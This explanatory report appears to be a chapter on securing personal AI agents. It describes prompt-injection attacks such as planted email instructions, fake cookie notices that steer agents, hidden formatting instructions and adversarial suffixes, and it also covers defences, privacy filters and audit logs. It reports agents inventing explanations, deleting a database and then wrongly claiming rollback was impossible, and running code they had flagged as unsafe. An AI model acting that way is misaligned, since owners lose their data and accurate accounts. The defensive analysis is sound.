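If the agent tries to pay $120 or pay a different account, no rule matches and Progent blocks the payment. By default, it sends the agent an error message with the reason, so the agent can try something else. It can also stop the agent or ask the owner.

A language model writes the first rules from the owner's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Planted text could influence these proposals, so Progent checks them. If *A(P)* is the set of actions that the current rules *P* allow, new rules *P′* are a narrowing when they allow nothing new:

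*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

Progent automatically applies changes that only narrow an agent's permissions. It treats any other change as an expansion that needs approval. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new permissions, so tricking the model can't make an expansion pass as a narrowing.

Shi and colleagues give the example of an owner who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list emailed by Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list turns out to require summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, so the model proposes broader permissions. Once the agent finds the right Slack account, the model narrows the rule to allow messages only to that account. One of the recent emails contains planted instructions to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and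 the agent still posts the summary.

With GPT-4o as the model, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% of the time with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent kept its ability to complete tasks on both. The approval step can't explain these results, because the researchers assumed an owner who accepts every expansion. Most of the improvement came from the first set of rules, which the model writes before it sees any untrusted text. On AgentDojo, those rules alone cut the rate to 2.5%.

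The best current models resist far more attacks than GPT-4o did, so Progent would add less protection to them. Its approval step would still matter against attacks that the model fails to resist. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, few enough that an owner might read them. On the plumber's errand, a change allowing payment to an account named in an email would need approval.

### Why screens make planning ahead hard

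CaMeL and Progent work best when an action has a clear meaning. For example, CaMeL's interpreter can check the recipient of an email before sending it. But when an agent works through the screen, its action may be just a click at a certain point, which could log in, delete a file or open a malicious website, depending on what is there.

A planner that never sees the screen also can't check whether the browser is open or a cookie notice is covering the page. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the planner write a program with branches for the situations it might meet. At each branch, the reading model examines the screen and answers a question, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch. These plans are much longer than the ones CaMeL needs on AgentDojo.

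| Average per plan | AgentDojo | Screen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of a screen plan consists of fallbacks that the agent does not use on a given attempt.

The researchers tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop programs, and report that it kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of 109 tasks the unprotected agent had completed, the protected one completed 62 (57%) when it had five attempts at each, and 31 (28%) on the first attempt. The first-attempt figure is more relevant for an errand that includes a payment. The comparison is slightly unfair to the protected agent, since the unprotected one might also have failed some of the 109 on a second try.

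Success depended mainly on the planning model. In a smaller comparison of nine planners, the best, GPT-5, solved 12 of 17 tasks. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may be smaller now. The protected agent used about 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected one. Fides, a related design that Microsoft describes in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used far more here, about 30 times as many. It calls the planner again at every step while hiding untrusted data from it.

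An attacker who can't add steps to the agent's plan may still be able to choose among those already in it, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the reading model mistook it for a real one. The agent followed its branch for closing cookie notices, clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code stopped only some versions of the attack. A second model used to check the first had trouble telling fake notices from real ones without blocking useful work. Redirecting a bank transfer this way would be harder, because the attacker would have to produce several false answers that fit the plan.

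Writing rules for web pages is difficult for a similar reason. A page mixes the site's own content with advertisements and other people's comments. *Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) points out that software has to work out what the agent should be allowed to do on a page from the page's structure, which includes the attacker's content. The paper's system tries to give the agent only the access that the task needs on each page.

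### Sandboxes and separate identities

A sandbox is an enclosed environment in which the operating system decides which files a program can open and whether it can reach the network. It limits an agent without tracking the agent's plan or data. According to OpenAI's documentation for Codex, the sandbox determines what Codex can do, and a separate approval policy determines when it must ask for approval. On a user's own computer, the sandbox typically confines Codex to the current project's folder, and network access is off by default.

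A programmer can often work offline, but an agent needs network access to email a plumber. Once a sandbox allows email, an attacker can get the agent to send private data in an ordinary-looking message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) therefore recommends combining a sandbox, which blocks access to whole areas of the computer, with CaMeL, which checks where the data in each permitted email came from.

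An owner can also give the agent its own identity. 1Password describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on their main laptop and was alarmed by how much it could reach. The customer moved it to a separate Mac mini and gave it its own email address and password account, "as if it were a new hire". The agent can then access only what its owner shares, and the owner can cut it off by closing its accounts.

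For the plumber's errand, the owner could forward the quote to the agent's address and give the agent an $80 prepaid card. An attacker who took over the agent could take the $80 but not read the owner's bank notices. But the owner would have to find the quote themselves, which is part of what they wanted the agent to do.

OpenAI combines several of these measures for agents that its staff run continuously. OpenAI's *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists Codex's sandbox, agent identities, automatic review of actions, monitoring and a trusted control plane, which is the set of services that manages the agents from outside. If an agent can't alter those services, an attacker who takes it over can't use it to remove the agent's limits.

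OpenAI also started the project that became OpenClaw Enterprise, a free control plane for organisations, and later donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. Lin (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Enterprise* that the software places a hard boundary between trusted and untrusted work and adds sandboxes, model-based review and detailed permissions. OpenAI and the software company Red Hat are testing it internally. One of OpenAI's agents, Androidclaw, investigates bug reports for an app, writes fixes and merges them into the code.

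OpenAI's agents have full access to code and plugins, so the company has not solved the problem by limiting their authority. *Running Codex safely* describes an OpenAI security team that reviews suspicious activity and uses logs to see how often the network sandbox blocks something. Households have no such team. In September, Lin considered OpenClaw Enterprise suitable for internal pilots, with a first full release due later in the year. Organisations have to run it on their own infrastructure.

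### What full protection would require

These designs are hard to compare because they protect against different things. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu et al., 2026) proposes a common standard, called intent-to-execution integrity, and argues that an agent is secure against attack only if it meets the standard's four conditions at once. The table applies these conditions to the plumber's errand and gives the paper's ratings of CaMeL, Progent and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's sandboxed version of OpenClaw.

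| Condition | Example of a failure | CaMeL | Progent | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity: every action comes from the owner's instructions | An email makes the agent forward a password-reset message | Full | Partial | None |
| Data flow integrity: data goes only where it is allowed to go | The agent's reply to the plumber includes a bank balance | Full | Only what its rules specify | None |
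| Judgment integrity: irrelevant text does not change a decision | A boast in one plumber's quote makes the agent choose it over a better one | None | None | None |
| Tool integrity: each add-on does only what it advertises | A payment skill secretly copies saved card numbers | None | None | Partial |

The list is based on what an agent does at each step. It makes a decision, puts together an action, and runs the software that carries the action out. An attacker can distort the decision, insert an unwanted action, put the wrong data into a legitimate action, or supply malicious software. Each condition rules out one of these attacks.

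Tool integrity is a practical concern for OpenClaw's users. Qu and colleagues cite an audit of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one security weakness. A sandbox can keep a malicious skill away from most files, but it can't stop the skill from misusing the files it needs to do its advertised job.

Judgment integrity is the hardest to enforce. If *q* is the owner's request, *d* is the material the agent has to read, *δ* is irrelevant text that an attacker adds, and *J* is the agent's decision, the condition is:

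*J(q, d ⊕ δ)* = *J(q, d)*

If an owner asks an agent to choose the best of three plumbers, the model making the choice needs to read all three quotes, so software can't simply withhold them. The software would have to separate relevant claims, such as a ten-year guarantee, from empty ones, which itself requires judgement. Qu and colleagues know of no method that ensures this separation.

Their standard concerns attacks, so it does not cover an agent that misunderstands its owner. CaMeL's planner could write an excessive plan even without an attacker. Foerster and colleagues note, however, that the owner can inspect the plan before the agent acts.

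### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

Suppose the plumber's email says that new customers must fill in a booking form before they pay. CaMeL's planner does not have access to the email, so its plan has no step for the form and the errand stops. Giving the planner access would solve this, but it would also let an attacker's email change the plan. Progent can add the step if the owner approves it, so the outcome again depends on how carefully the owner reads the approval prompt.

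The problem gets harder when several agents work together. One agent may read an email and pass a summary to a second, which treats the summary as a trusted request and writes a plan from it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) shows that planted text can spread between agents this way even if CaMeL protects each one separately, so the boundary between agents needs rules too.

### Who writes the rules?

The guarantees of CaMeL and Progent depend on how well their rules are written. A rule that lets an agent email anyone in the owner's contacts will not stop it from sending a bank statement to the wrong contact. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people who write Progent's rules by hand are likely to make mistakes, even with tools that check for some of them.

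The DeepMind team acknowledged that CaMeL's users have to write and maintain security policies, and that frequent approval prompts could wear them out. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, wrote that he has trouble thinking such policies through. Each new tool also adds work, because a rule for sending email, for example, is of little use for a service that shares photos.

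Companies could write many of these rules for their customers. Progent supports layers of fixed rules in order of priority, and a lower layer can't permit what a higher one forbids. For example, a provider could forbid password changes for everyone, and each owner could add a spending limit. Sensible defaults would cover common dangers but not personal decisions, such as which relatives may know about an illness.

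Some harmful actions would remain possible even with careful rules, because the software cannot distinguish them from useful ones. A rule that lets an agent edit the household budget also lets it change the entry for last month's gas bill by mistake. A stricter rule could allow the agent only to add new lines, which would protect the old figures but also prevent the agent from correcting a wrong one.

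## Does keeping the model or the sensitive data on the device solve the problem?

Enforced rules can limit what an agent does, but a hosted model still receives the data it works on. An owner or a company can reduce this exposure by running the model on the device, covering private parts of each screen before the client sends it, or using confidential computing. Confidential computing processes data on remote hardware designed to prevent the hardware's operator from reading it.

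| Arrangement | What leaves the device | What the owner has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Local model | Only what the agent's actions send, such as the reply to the plumber | The model and client on the device |
| Local filter, hosted model | Screens with private parts covered | The filter to cover the right things, and the provider with the rest |
| Confidential computing | All the data the model needs, encrypted for a server that has proved what software it runs | The company that designs the system, and anyone who can physically reach the server |

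### How well local models operate a phone

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs*, ran an agent on a Xiaomi 17, a recent high-end phone. The apps ran on an emulated phone, but the Xiaomi did all the agent's processing. The agent's model, Qwen3-4B, has 4 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up about 2 GB of memory, and the model needs more while running. The agent completed 27 of AndroidWorld's 116 tasks (23%). It completed 38% of the easy tasks but only 7% of the rest.

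With the best-performing software, a phone's AI processor read about 900 tokens a second but wrote fewer than 20, so an agent that wrote out its reasoning before every tap took 34.8 seconds per step. The researchers' system instead gives the model a lettered list of possible actions and takes the letter the model rates most likely. The model writes a short explanation only when no letter is clearly ahead. The system cut the time to 5.2 seconds per step. Over the 18.6 steps Gu and colleagues measured for an average screen task, the wait would fall from about 11 minutes to about a minute and a half.

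Small models perform better when they don't have to run within a phone's limits. *AndroidFlux* reran several agents on AndroidWorld in the same set-up, apparently on ordinary servers. The memory column below shows how much memory the models' weights would need at 4 bits per parameter.

| Agent or model in *AndroidFlux* (2026) | Parameters | Memory for weights | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
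| Qwen3-VL-2B | 2 billion | 1 GB | 28.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 4 billion | 2 GB | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8 billion | 4 GB | 54.3% |
| Mobile-Agent-v3-7B | 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 67.2% |
| MobileRun with Gemini Flash 3.0 | Hosted | None on the device | 81.9% |

When Dong and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-4B on a phone, it completed only about 11% of its tasks. They had compressed its weights and shrunk its screenshots to 512 by 512 pixels, because a full-size screenshot took more than 80 seconds to process. Shrinking removes details that a model needs to tap the right spot. Their best agent avoided this by using the text description of the screen that Android provides for accessibility tools.

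A well-equipped laptop can hold a much larger model, such as Qwen-UI-Agent-27B, an open model trained to operate phones. Its weights would need about 13.5 GB at 4 bits. *Trace2World* (2026) lists its success rate as 82.1% on MobileWorld, a harder successor to AndroidWorld. The same table lists 70.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 67.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, both of which now have successors. A smaller open model, UI-Venus-2-9B, reached 65.8%.

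These scores probably overstate how well the specialised models perform. Trace2World took most of them from other reports, and developers' own figures often fall when someone else repeats the test. For example, the developer of the FinalRun agent reported 97.4% on AndroidWorld, but AndroidFlux measured 71.6%. *Coati* (2026) found a similar gap for several agents and attributed it to choices about how to run the test.

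Scores also fall on real phones and commercial apps. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports that its agent scored 82.6% on AndroidWorld but 42.0% on a test with physical phones. In *AndroidDaily* (2026), which uses real commercial apps, the hosted Gemini 3 Flash completed 62.0% of tasks, while most models built to operate screens completed at most 29.7%.

A model that runs on a phone can currently handle only simple jobs, such as setting an alarm, and it often fails even at those. It would probably not finish the plumber's errand, which involves three apps. Failing partway through can also be worse than not trying, for example if the agent confirms the appointment but never pays the deposit. An owner with a powerful laptop loses much less capability by running the model locally, at least on benchmark tasks.

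### Finding and covering what is private

A filter lets the owner keep using the stronger hosted model. The filter has to find the private items on each screen, work out which ones the task needs, and cover the others. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can do this. Human annotators marked the private items in 4,080 screenshots from 241 phone and computer tasks, and labelled each item's category, risk level and whether the task required it.

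Eight vision models then tried to do the same. On average, they could tell whether an Android screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time, but they found only 52.9% of the private items. On computers, where screens hold more text, they found 13.5%. They located an item and got all its labels right in 8.8% of cases on Android and 0.6% on computers.

The first version of the study, from January 2026, also put a filter in front of a working agent. The open model Qwen3-VL looked for private items, and the software covered them with black rectangles. Gemini 3 Pro then planned the agent's actions on MobileWorld.

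| What the filter covered | Share of private information covered | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 55.6% |
| High-risk items | 3.0% | 41.6% |
| High- and medium-risk items | 11.9% | 7.5% |
| All private items | 48.0% | 3.3% |
| All private items except those the task needed | 25.5% | 8.1% |

Leaving the necessary items visible barely helped, though it should have restored most of the lost success. The researchers mainly blame the detector, which missed some private items and covered others that the agent needed. Small errors also add up. In a 20-step task where every step must go right, a fall in accuracy from about 97% to 88% per step is enough to cut the success rate from 55.6% to 7.5%.

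Covering an item works well once the filter has found it. When the team placed black rectangles according to the human labels, two strong models failed to recover 93% to 98% of the private items from the covered screenshots. Doing this automatically on a phone is difficult. The version of Qwen3-VL in the detection tests has 235 billion parameters, far too many for any phone. The study does not give the total delay for its live test, but reports that a small model can replace the private text in a screenshot with invented text in about a second.

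### How CAPED keeps what the task needs

Shen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CAPED*, start from the task instead of the private items. Their filter, which they described in June 2026, works like this:

1. At the start of a task, a small local model replaces names in the owner's instruction with placeholders. It also notes what the task needs, such as the email app and messages from the plumber.
2. For each screenshot, the software checks which app is open. It normally leaves a settings page visible, covers the pictures in a photo gallery, and covers both text and pictures in a messaging app.
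3. It divides the screen into text, icons and pictures, then uncovers the ones that match the task. For a picture, it asks a vision model whether the subject appears in it.
4. It sends the covered screenshot to the hosted model, using the same placeholder for the same name on every screen.

On the plumber's errand, this should leave the plumber's message visible and cover the clinic's.

To measure the privacy gain, the researchers planted private facts in the apps for 28 tasks and had GPT-5.4 look for them in the screenshots that the agent sent. They counted only facts that the task did not need, and gave each a weight *w* from 1 to 3 according to its sensitivity:

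leakage = total *w* of the facts found ÷ total *w* of the facts planted

Leakage is the weighted share of the planted facts that GPT-5.4 found. If the facts were a prescription (weight 3), a friend's message (2) and a shopping preference (1), and GPT-5.4 found only the message, leakage would be 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. Across the tasks that the agent completed, CAPED reduced leakage from 76.6% to 26.8%. Replacing just names and other identifying text reduced it only to 75.2%, because most of the planted facts were still visible in other forms.

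The gain was much smaller in the real apps, where leakage fell from 43.3% to 34.7% across nine tasks in Gmail, Google Drive and Google Photos. These apps show the item the task needs next to many others, which makes it hard to separate. Among completed tasks, leakage was 61.4% for open-ended requests that didn't name a target and 19.1% for the rest, since a request like "check my latest receipt" requires the agent to look through several receipts. The filter also treats unrecognised apps as public, so it could leave a little-known health app unprotected.

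CAPED reduces task success less than GUIGuard's filter does. On AndroidWorld, an agent completed 77 of the 116 tasks (66.4%) without CAPED and 64 (55.2%) with it. CAPED seldom covered a button that the agent needed. More often, the altered screens led the agent to take a different route and run out of steps. PriMobiBench's blurring involved a similar trade-off between privacy and correct actions.

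The filter added 5.7 seconds at the start of each task and 2.3 seconds per step, or about half a minute for a typical 12-step task. The researchers ran it on computers more powerful than a phone, so the delay on a phone would probably be longer.

### How CORE divides the work between two models

*CORE* (Fan, Niu and colleagues, 2025) has a local model read the whole screen and a hosted model make the decisions. The software divides the text description of the screen into blocks, such as a search bar or a list of messages. For each block, the local model suggests what the agent could do there without revealing the details. The hosted model chooses a suggestion or writes a better one, and the local model then sends the hosted model the block that seems most useful. If that block isn't enough for a decision, the local model sends another.

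With GPT-4o as the hosted model and the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the local one, CORE sent 55.6% fewer screen elements and 70.5% fewer sensitive elements to GPT-4o on 143 simple tasks. It completed 69.2% of the tasks, compared with 74.1% for GPT-4o alone and 32.9% for Gemma alone.

On harder tasks, the same pair sent 35.0% fewer elements and completed 37.8% of tasks, compared with 44.9% for GPT-4o alone. It sent only 12% fewer elements about finance and security, which many owners would most like to keep private. CORE has to let the hosted model request more blocks, because success on the simple tasks fell to 36.4% when the model could receive only one. But a provider that wanted more data could use these requests to get the whole screen, block by block.

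CORE took 1.5 to 1.7 times as long as GPT-4o alone, even though the local models ran on a powerful desktop graphics card. The models are old, and a current local model would probably choose blocks better.

All three filters still send the provider any data the task requires. The plumber's email reaches the hosted model and is subject to the provider's usual retention terms.

### What a device checks before it uses a confidential server

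Confidential computing allows a large model to work with all the data. Apple's version, Private Cloud Compute, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. As Apple described it in June 2024, it works as follows:

1. Apple publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of every software version that its servers may run. It uses a public log in which outsiders can detect any later change or deletion.
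2. When a server starts, its security chip records the fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key that Apple has certified.
3. The owner's device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint in the log. If either check fails, the device does not use that server.
4. The device encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the checks can read it. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the device's internet address from Apple.
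5. The server runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the request. It has no remote-login tool that Apple's staff could use to look at the data.

Researchers can download the server software, run it on their own Macs and compare it with the public log. Apple has also released the source code for some components and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. This protects users better than a promise to delete data. If a court ordered Apple to start keeping requests, Apple would have to change the software, and devices would not use the new version until its fingerprint was in the log.

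Google introduced a similar system, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips and uses protected memory in AMD processors. The device checks the identity and software of the server it connects to before sending data through an encrypted channel. Servers further inside the system check one another against reference values that Google maintains.

Google published a technical description of the system and hired the security company NCC Group to review it. NCC found a timing weakness in the relay that could identify a user under some conditions, which Google considered a low risk. NCC concluded that Google had tightly limited who could reach users' data, but that the company could still expose the data if it decided to do so as an organisation.

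That exception applies to Apple too, since each company controls most of the system that protects users from the company itself. Apple designs the security chip, certifies its keys and writes the iPhone software that performs the checks. Researchers can examine the published software, but they can't open the servers in Apple's data centres, and they might miss a flaw that someone has hidden well.

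Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to monitor the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys from protected systems made by Intel and AMD, in some cases including the keys used to prove what software a server is running. An attacker with such a key could make an unsafe server pass a device's checks. The attacker has to tamper with a server in person, so the device's owner has to trust the data centre's guards and technicians as well as its software.

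Confidential computing could also help owners detect silent updates to the model, if the public log included a fingerprint of the model's weights. But a provider that can't read requests has a harder time spotting abuse. Only the provider can add confidential computing to a hosted agent.

### What a fooled or mistaken agent can still do

All these arrangements restrict who can read the data that the model receives, but not what the agent does afterwards. If a local model follows instructions planted in an email, the client forwards the password-reset message to the attacker just as it would for a hosted model, even though no AI provider receives it. A confidential server can prove which software it runs, but not that the model will make a good decision. Apple said in January 2026 that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on its devices and Private Cloud Compute, yet the new Siri meets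 all three of Willison's conditions for data theft.

A filter might reduce the damage, since a model that never receives the bank notices can't copy them into an email. Shen and colleagues did not test this, and they exclude prompt injection from the threats that CAPED is meant to stop.

There is little direct evidence on how well small local models resist prompt injection. *MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) tested a phone agent based on Qwen3.8-27B, which a powerful laptop could run. Attacks fully succeeded in 13 of 110 tasks, or about 12%. This rate can't be compared directly with PromptArmor's results for hosted models, because the attacks and tasks were different. It is also weak evidence of how well a 4-billion-parameter model on a phone would resist attacks.

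A low attack success rate for a small model could be misleading. When Debenedetti and colleagues introduced AgentDojo in 2024, they found that more capable models were often easier to attack, because weaker ones failed to carry out the attacker's task. A model that completes 23% of ordinary phone tasks would probably fail at many of an attacker's tasks too. It would lose this protection as it improved, unless its developers also trained it to ignore planted instructions.

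Attackers have an advantage against open models because they can download the weights. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* how to use a model's internal calculations to search for text that makes it disobey its safety training. An attacker can run this search on their own copy of the model the owner uses, without a provider noticing. With a closed model, the attacker has to test attacks through an account that the provider can monitor and block.

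Small models may also make more mistakes even when no one is attacking them. In Laban and colleagues' document test, GPT-5 Mini preserved much less of the content than the frontier models did.

A local reviewer model, such as the roughly 2-billion-parameter MobileGrail, can prevent some of the harm by checking each action before the agent takes it. On a phone, the model's input can hold only a short history, so MobileGrail keeps running notes on what the owner has authorised and what the agent has done. It records on-screen instructions separately from the owner's, so that planted text does not become part of the owner's request. If the agent read the plumber's account number at the second step and chose a different payee at the ninth, the notes would show the mismatch.

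With MobileGrail, fully successful attacks on the Qwen agent fell from 13 to 3, and completed tasks rose from 48 to 58. On the researchers' own benchmark, it stopped 76.2% of violations and intervened too early in 5.2% of cases. Each check took a median of 4.7 seconds on a phone processor, about as long as a check by the hosted Gemini 3.8 Flash. An owner could therefore use MobileGrail without sending screens to another company, but it would miss nearly one violation in four and roughly double the time Dong and colleagues' agent needs for each step.

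With a local model, the owner can also cut off the agent's internet access, which a hosted model needs. An owner could let an offline agent search old letters for a boiler guarantee or sort a folder of medical bills. Planted text could not make the agent send any of this to an attacker while it was offline, though the agent could still delete or alter files unless its access was read-only. The plumber's errand can't be done offline, because the agent has to send a reply and a payment.

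## What do activity logs and undo functions make possible?

In September 2026 Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had read and uploaded private messages from his Mac without permission. Meta denied it. An activity log, a record of what an agent read, decided and did, could have settled the dispute. Without one, outsiders had to rely on Aten's memory and their own experiments.

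### The disputed Mac messages

In *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS*, Heer (2026) reports that, according to Meta, Muse can read the Mac's Messages database only if the owner has turned on both Full Disk Access and Muse's Messages connector. Heer also reports that Aten said he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found the connector switched on in Muse's settings.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) tested Meta's claim using Micro.blog, a Mac app he develops that, like Muse, runs outside Apple's sandbox. He added code to open the Messages database, but macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. He then tried to get around the block by having the app control Terminal, which might have that access. macOS displayed another prompt, which he thinks Aten would have noticed.

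Another developer, Jeff Johnson, recorded what happens when someone opens Muse on a Mac for the first time. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, quotes his finding that an app can only open the right page of System Settings, where the owner has to grant Full Disk Access by hand. Johnson concluded that Aten must have granted it at some point. Tsai agrees, and suspects that Aten either forgot or didn't understand what he was turning on.

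The tests are good evidence about Full Disk Access, but they don't explain how the connector came to be on. The order of events is also unclear. Heer reads Aten's follow-up article as suggesting that Aten turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read his messages afterward. Heer thinks this could point to a security flaw in macOS. A simpler possibility is that Muse copied the messages while it had access and later answered from the copy.

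Four dated records would have distinguished these explanations.

| Record | What it would have settled |
|---|---|
| Each change to Full Disk Access | Whether Aten ever granted it, and for how long |
| Each change to the Messages connector, and what caused it | Whether Aten, the app or an update switched it on |
| Each time Muse opened the Messages database | Whether Muse read it after Aten withdrew access |
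| Each transfer of message text to Meta's servers | Whether Muse was using an earlier copy |

Tsai complains that a Mac owner can't see what an app with Full Disk Access has done. The extra steps Tsai describes in macOS 27.3 make the owner's consent more explicit but don't record what the app reads afterwards.

### Why an agent's explanation is not a record

The only explanation Aten got from the system itself was Muse's statement that it had read his notifications. Reece writes that Muse clearly made this up, but it was believable because Muse does read notifications on some Android phones.

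A model answers a question about its past behaviour as it answers any other, by producing text that fits its input. Without a record from the client of how a message arrived, the model has nothing to look up and may produce a plausible explanation. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked an older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, how it had added 36 and 59. It described the school method of carrying the one, but their analysis of its internal calculations showed that it had combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

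A wrong explanation can also make an owner give up on a remedy that works. After Replit's coding agent wiped Jason Lemkin's database, it told him he could not roll the database back. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data.

Newer models may give more accurate explanations of their own behavior, but an owner can't tell a true explanation from an invented one without separate evidence. Ordinary software, such as the client, therefore has to log events as they happen, instead of relying on the model's description afterwards.

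### What a useful log entry contains

If an agent pays a plumber $120 instead of the agreed $80, a log can record the reason, which the bank statement omits. A useful entry for the payment would include the time and at least six other fields.

| Field | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Owner's request | "Find the email from the plumber, agree a time for next week and pay the deposit, up to $80" |
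| Data read | The plumber's email of 3 December, exactly as the client sent it to the model |
| Model and version | The model's name and release, as reported by the provider |
| Proposed action | Pay $120 to account 20417735 |
| Approval | None; the owner chose "always allow" for payments on 14 November |
| Result | The payment service accepted the payment and returned a reference number |

This entry shows the owner that a broad permission let the payment through. To find out why the agent proposed $120, they would compare the request with what the client sent to the model at that step. If the $80 limit was missing, the client had lost it. Otherwise, the model misread the limit or didn't follow it, and the plumber's email might show why.

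The log has to store the text the model received, which may differ from what a person sees. In tests of a commercial coding assistant, Eykholt and colleagues hid instructions in the formatting code of a bug report. A developer who opened the report saw only blank space, but the assistant processed the instructions. A log made of screenshots would not have shown them.

If an agent starts making a new kind of mistake, a log that records the model's version lets the owner check whether the mistakes began with an update. But the client can only record the version that the provider reports, so the check is only reliable if the provider reports it accurately.

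### How a hash chain reveals tampering

A log is weak evidence if the agent, an attacker or the company can rewrite it. A hash chain makes changes detectable by using a hash function *H*, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Changing one character gives a completely different fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint.

Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

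*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *entry*ᵢ)

Here ‖ means joining two pieces of text, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. In the example below, someone changes the second entry to make it look like the owner approved $120. The fingerprints are made up and much shorter than real ones, which typically have 64 characters.

| Step | Original entry | Original fingerprint | Altered entry | New fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
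| 1 | Read email requesting $120 | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
| 2 | Owner approved $80 | b04a | Owner approved $120 | e95d |
| 3 | Paid $120 | 3f92 | Unchanged | 61c8 |

If the forger changes only the text of entry 2, anyone who recalculates its fingerprint gets e95d instead of the stored b04a. To hide the change, the forger has to replace b04a with e95d. The third fingerprint depends on the second, so the forger also has to replace 3f92 with 61c8.

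After that, the altered log is consistent with itself, so nobody can detect the change from the log alone. Someone else must therefore hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. If the owner's phone has 3f92 and the log now ends in 61c8, the owner knows someone has changed the log. The same comparison reveals if someone has deleted the last entry, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain.

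The best place to keep the log's fingerprint depends on whom the owner distrusts. If a company keeps the log, the owner should hold the fingerprint. If the log is on the owner's laptop, the fingerprint should be on another device that the agent can't reach. Starting in 1995, a company called Surety printed a fingerprint of its customers' records in the *New York Times* each week, which made the fingerprint very hard to alter.

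The copy protects only the entries made before it, so the client has to send a new one often. Restoring the original text requires a backup. A hash chain also can't correct false entries or add missing ones. If the client had never recorded that it opened the Messages database, the chain would have been intact, but Aten would still have had no answer.

### Who holds the log in current products

Muse could keep its activity log separate from where the agent works. Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, explains that Meta divides each owner's cloud computer into two parts. The agent works in one, which holds the owner's files and the tools the agent runs. Security services run in the other, where the agent has no administrator rights even if it has full rights in its own part. Because Muse can build its own tools and edit itself, a log in the agent's part would be much easier to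 tamper with than one kept with the security services.

One of Meta's safeguards, Sentinel, handles every interaction between the agent and the outside world. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), it allows each proposed action, blocks it or sends it to the owner for approval. Sentinel therefore already has the information for two of the six fields, the proposed action and the approval. A log kept by Sentinel might have missed the key event in Aten's case, because the Messages database is on the Mac, not on Meta's cloud computer. The Mac app would need to keep its own log.

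Axios also reports that Meta is working on a confidential version of Muse, which it hopes to release by the end of 2026. In this version, Meta couldn't see what happens inside the owner's cloud computer. This would protect owners' privacy, but Meta would be less able to investigate a complaint like Aten's from its own records, so a log that the owner can open would matter more.

Dots also work on cloud computers, so OpenAI is in the best position to keep a full record of their steps. Owners can't even view a dot's individual memories.

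When Microsoft introduced the experimental Windows agent workspace in late 2025, its stated design aims were that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities and that Windows should be able to verify those activities with a tamper-evident audit log.

OpenClaw gives owners the most direct access to activity logs, because it saves its conversations and tool calls as text files on their own computers. The full conversation stays on disk after compaction, so an owner in Summer Yue's position can check whether the summary dropped an instruction. But the agent can usually reach these files too, and could rewrite them. Eykholt and colleagues, who examined OpenClaw's code in February 2026, found that it typically runs with all of its owner's rights and does not sandbox its main session by default. They warn that planted text could lead the agent to change its own settings or code and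 disable its security features.

### What IBM's tests found about company logs

Companies' own monitoring can miss what an agent does. The team behind the coding assistant had relied on the monitoring that its cloud service already used for ordinary applications. That monitoring did not flag the malicious commands because they came from a trusted internal service, not an outside address. Eykholt and colleagues tested a second commercial agent product in 2025 and could run commands of their choice on its servers too.

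Ordinary system logs record that a program ran a command or opened a file, but not which text led the agent to do so. Agent developers often divide each step into a thought (the model's reasoning), an action (what it did) and an observation (what came back). Eykholt and colleagues found that companies did not always log these. In one product, the model noted that the code it was asked to write might be unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. An investigator with only the system logs would see the command but not the ignored warning.

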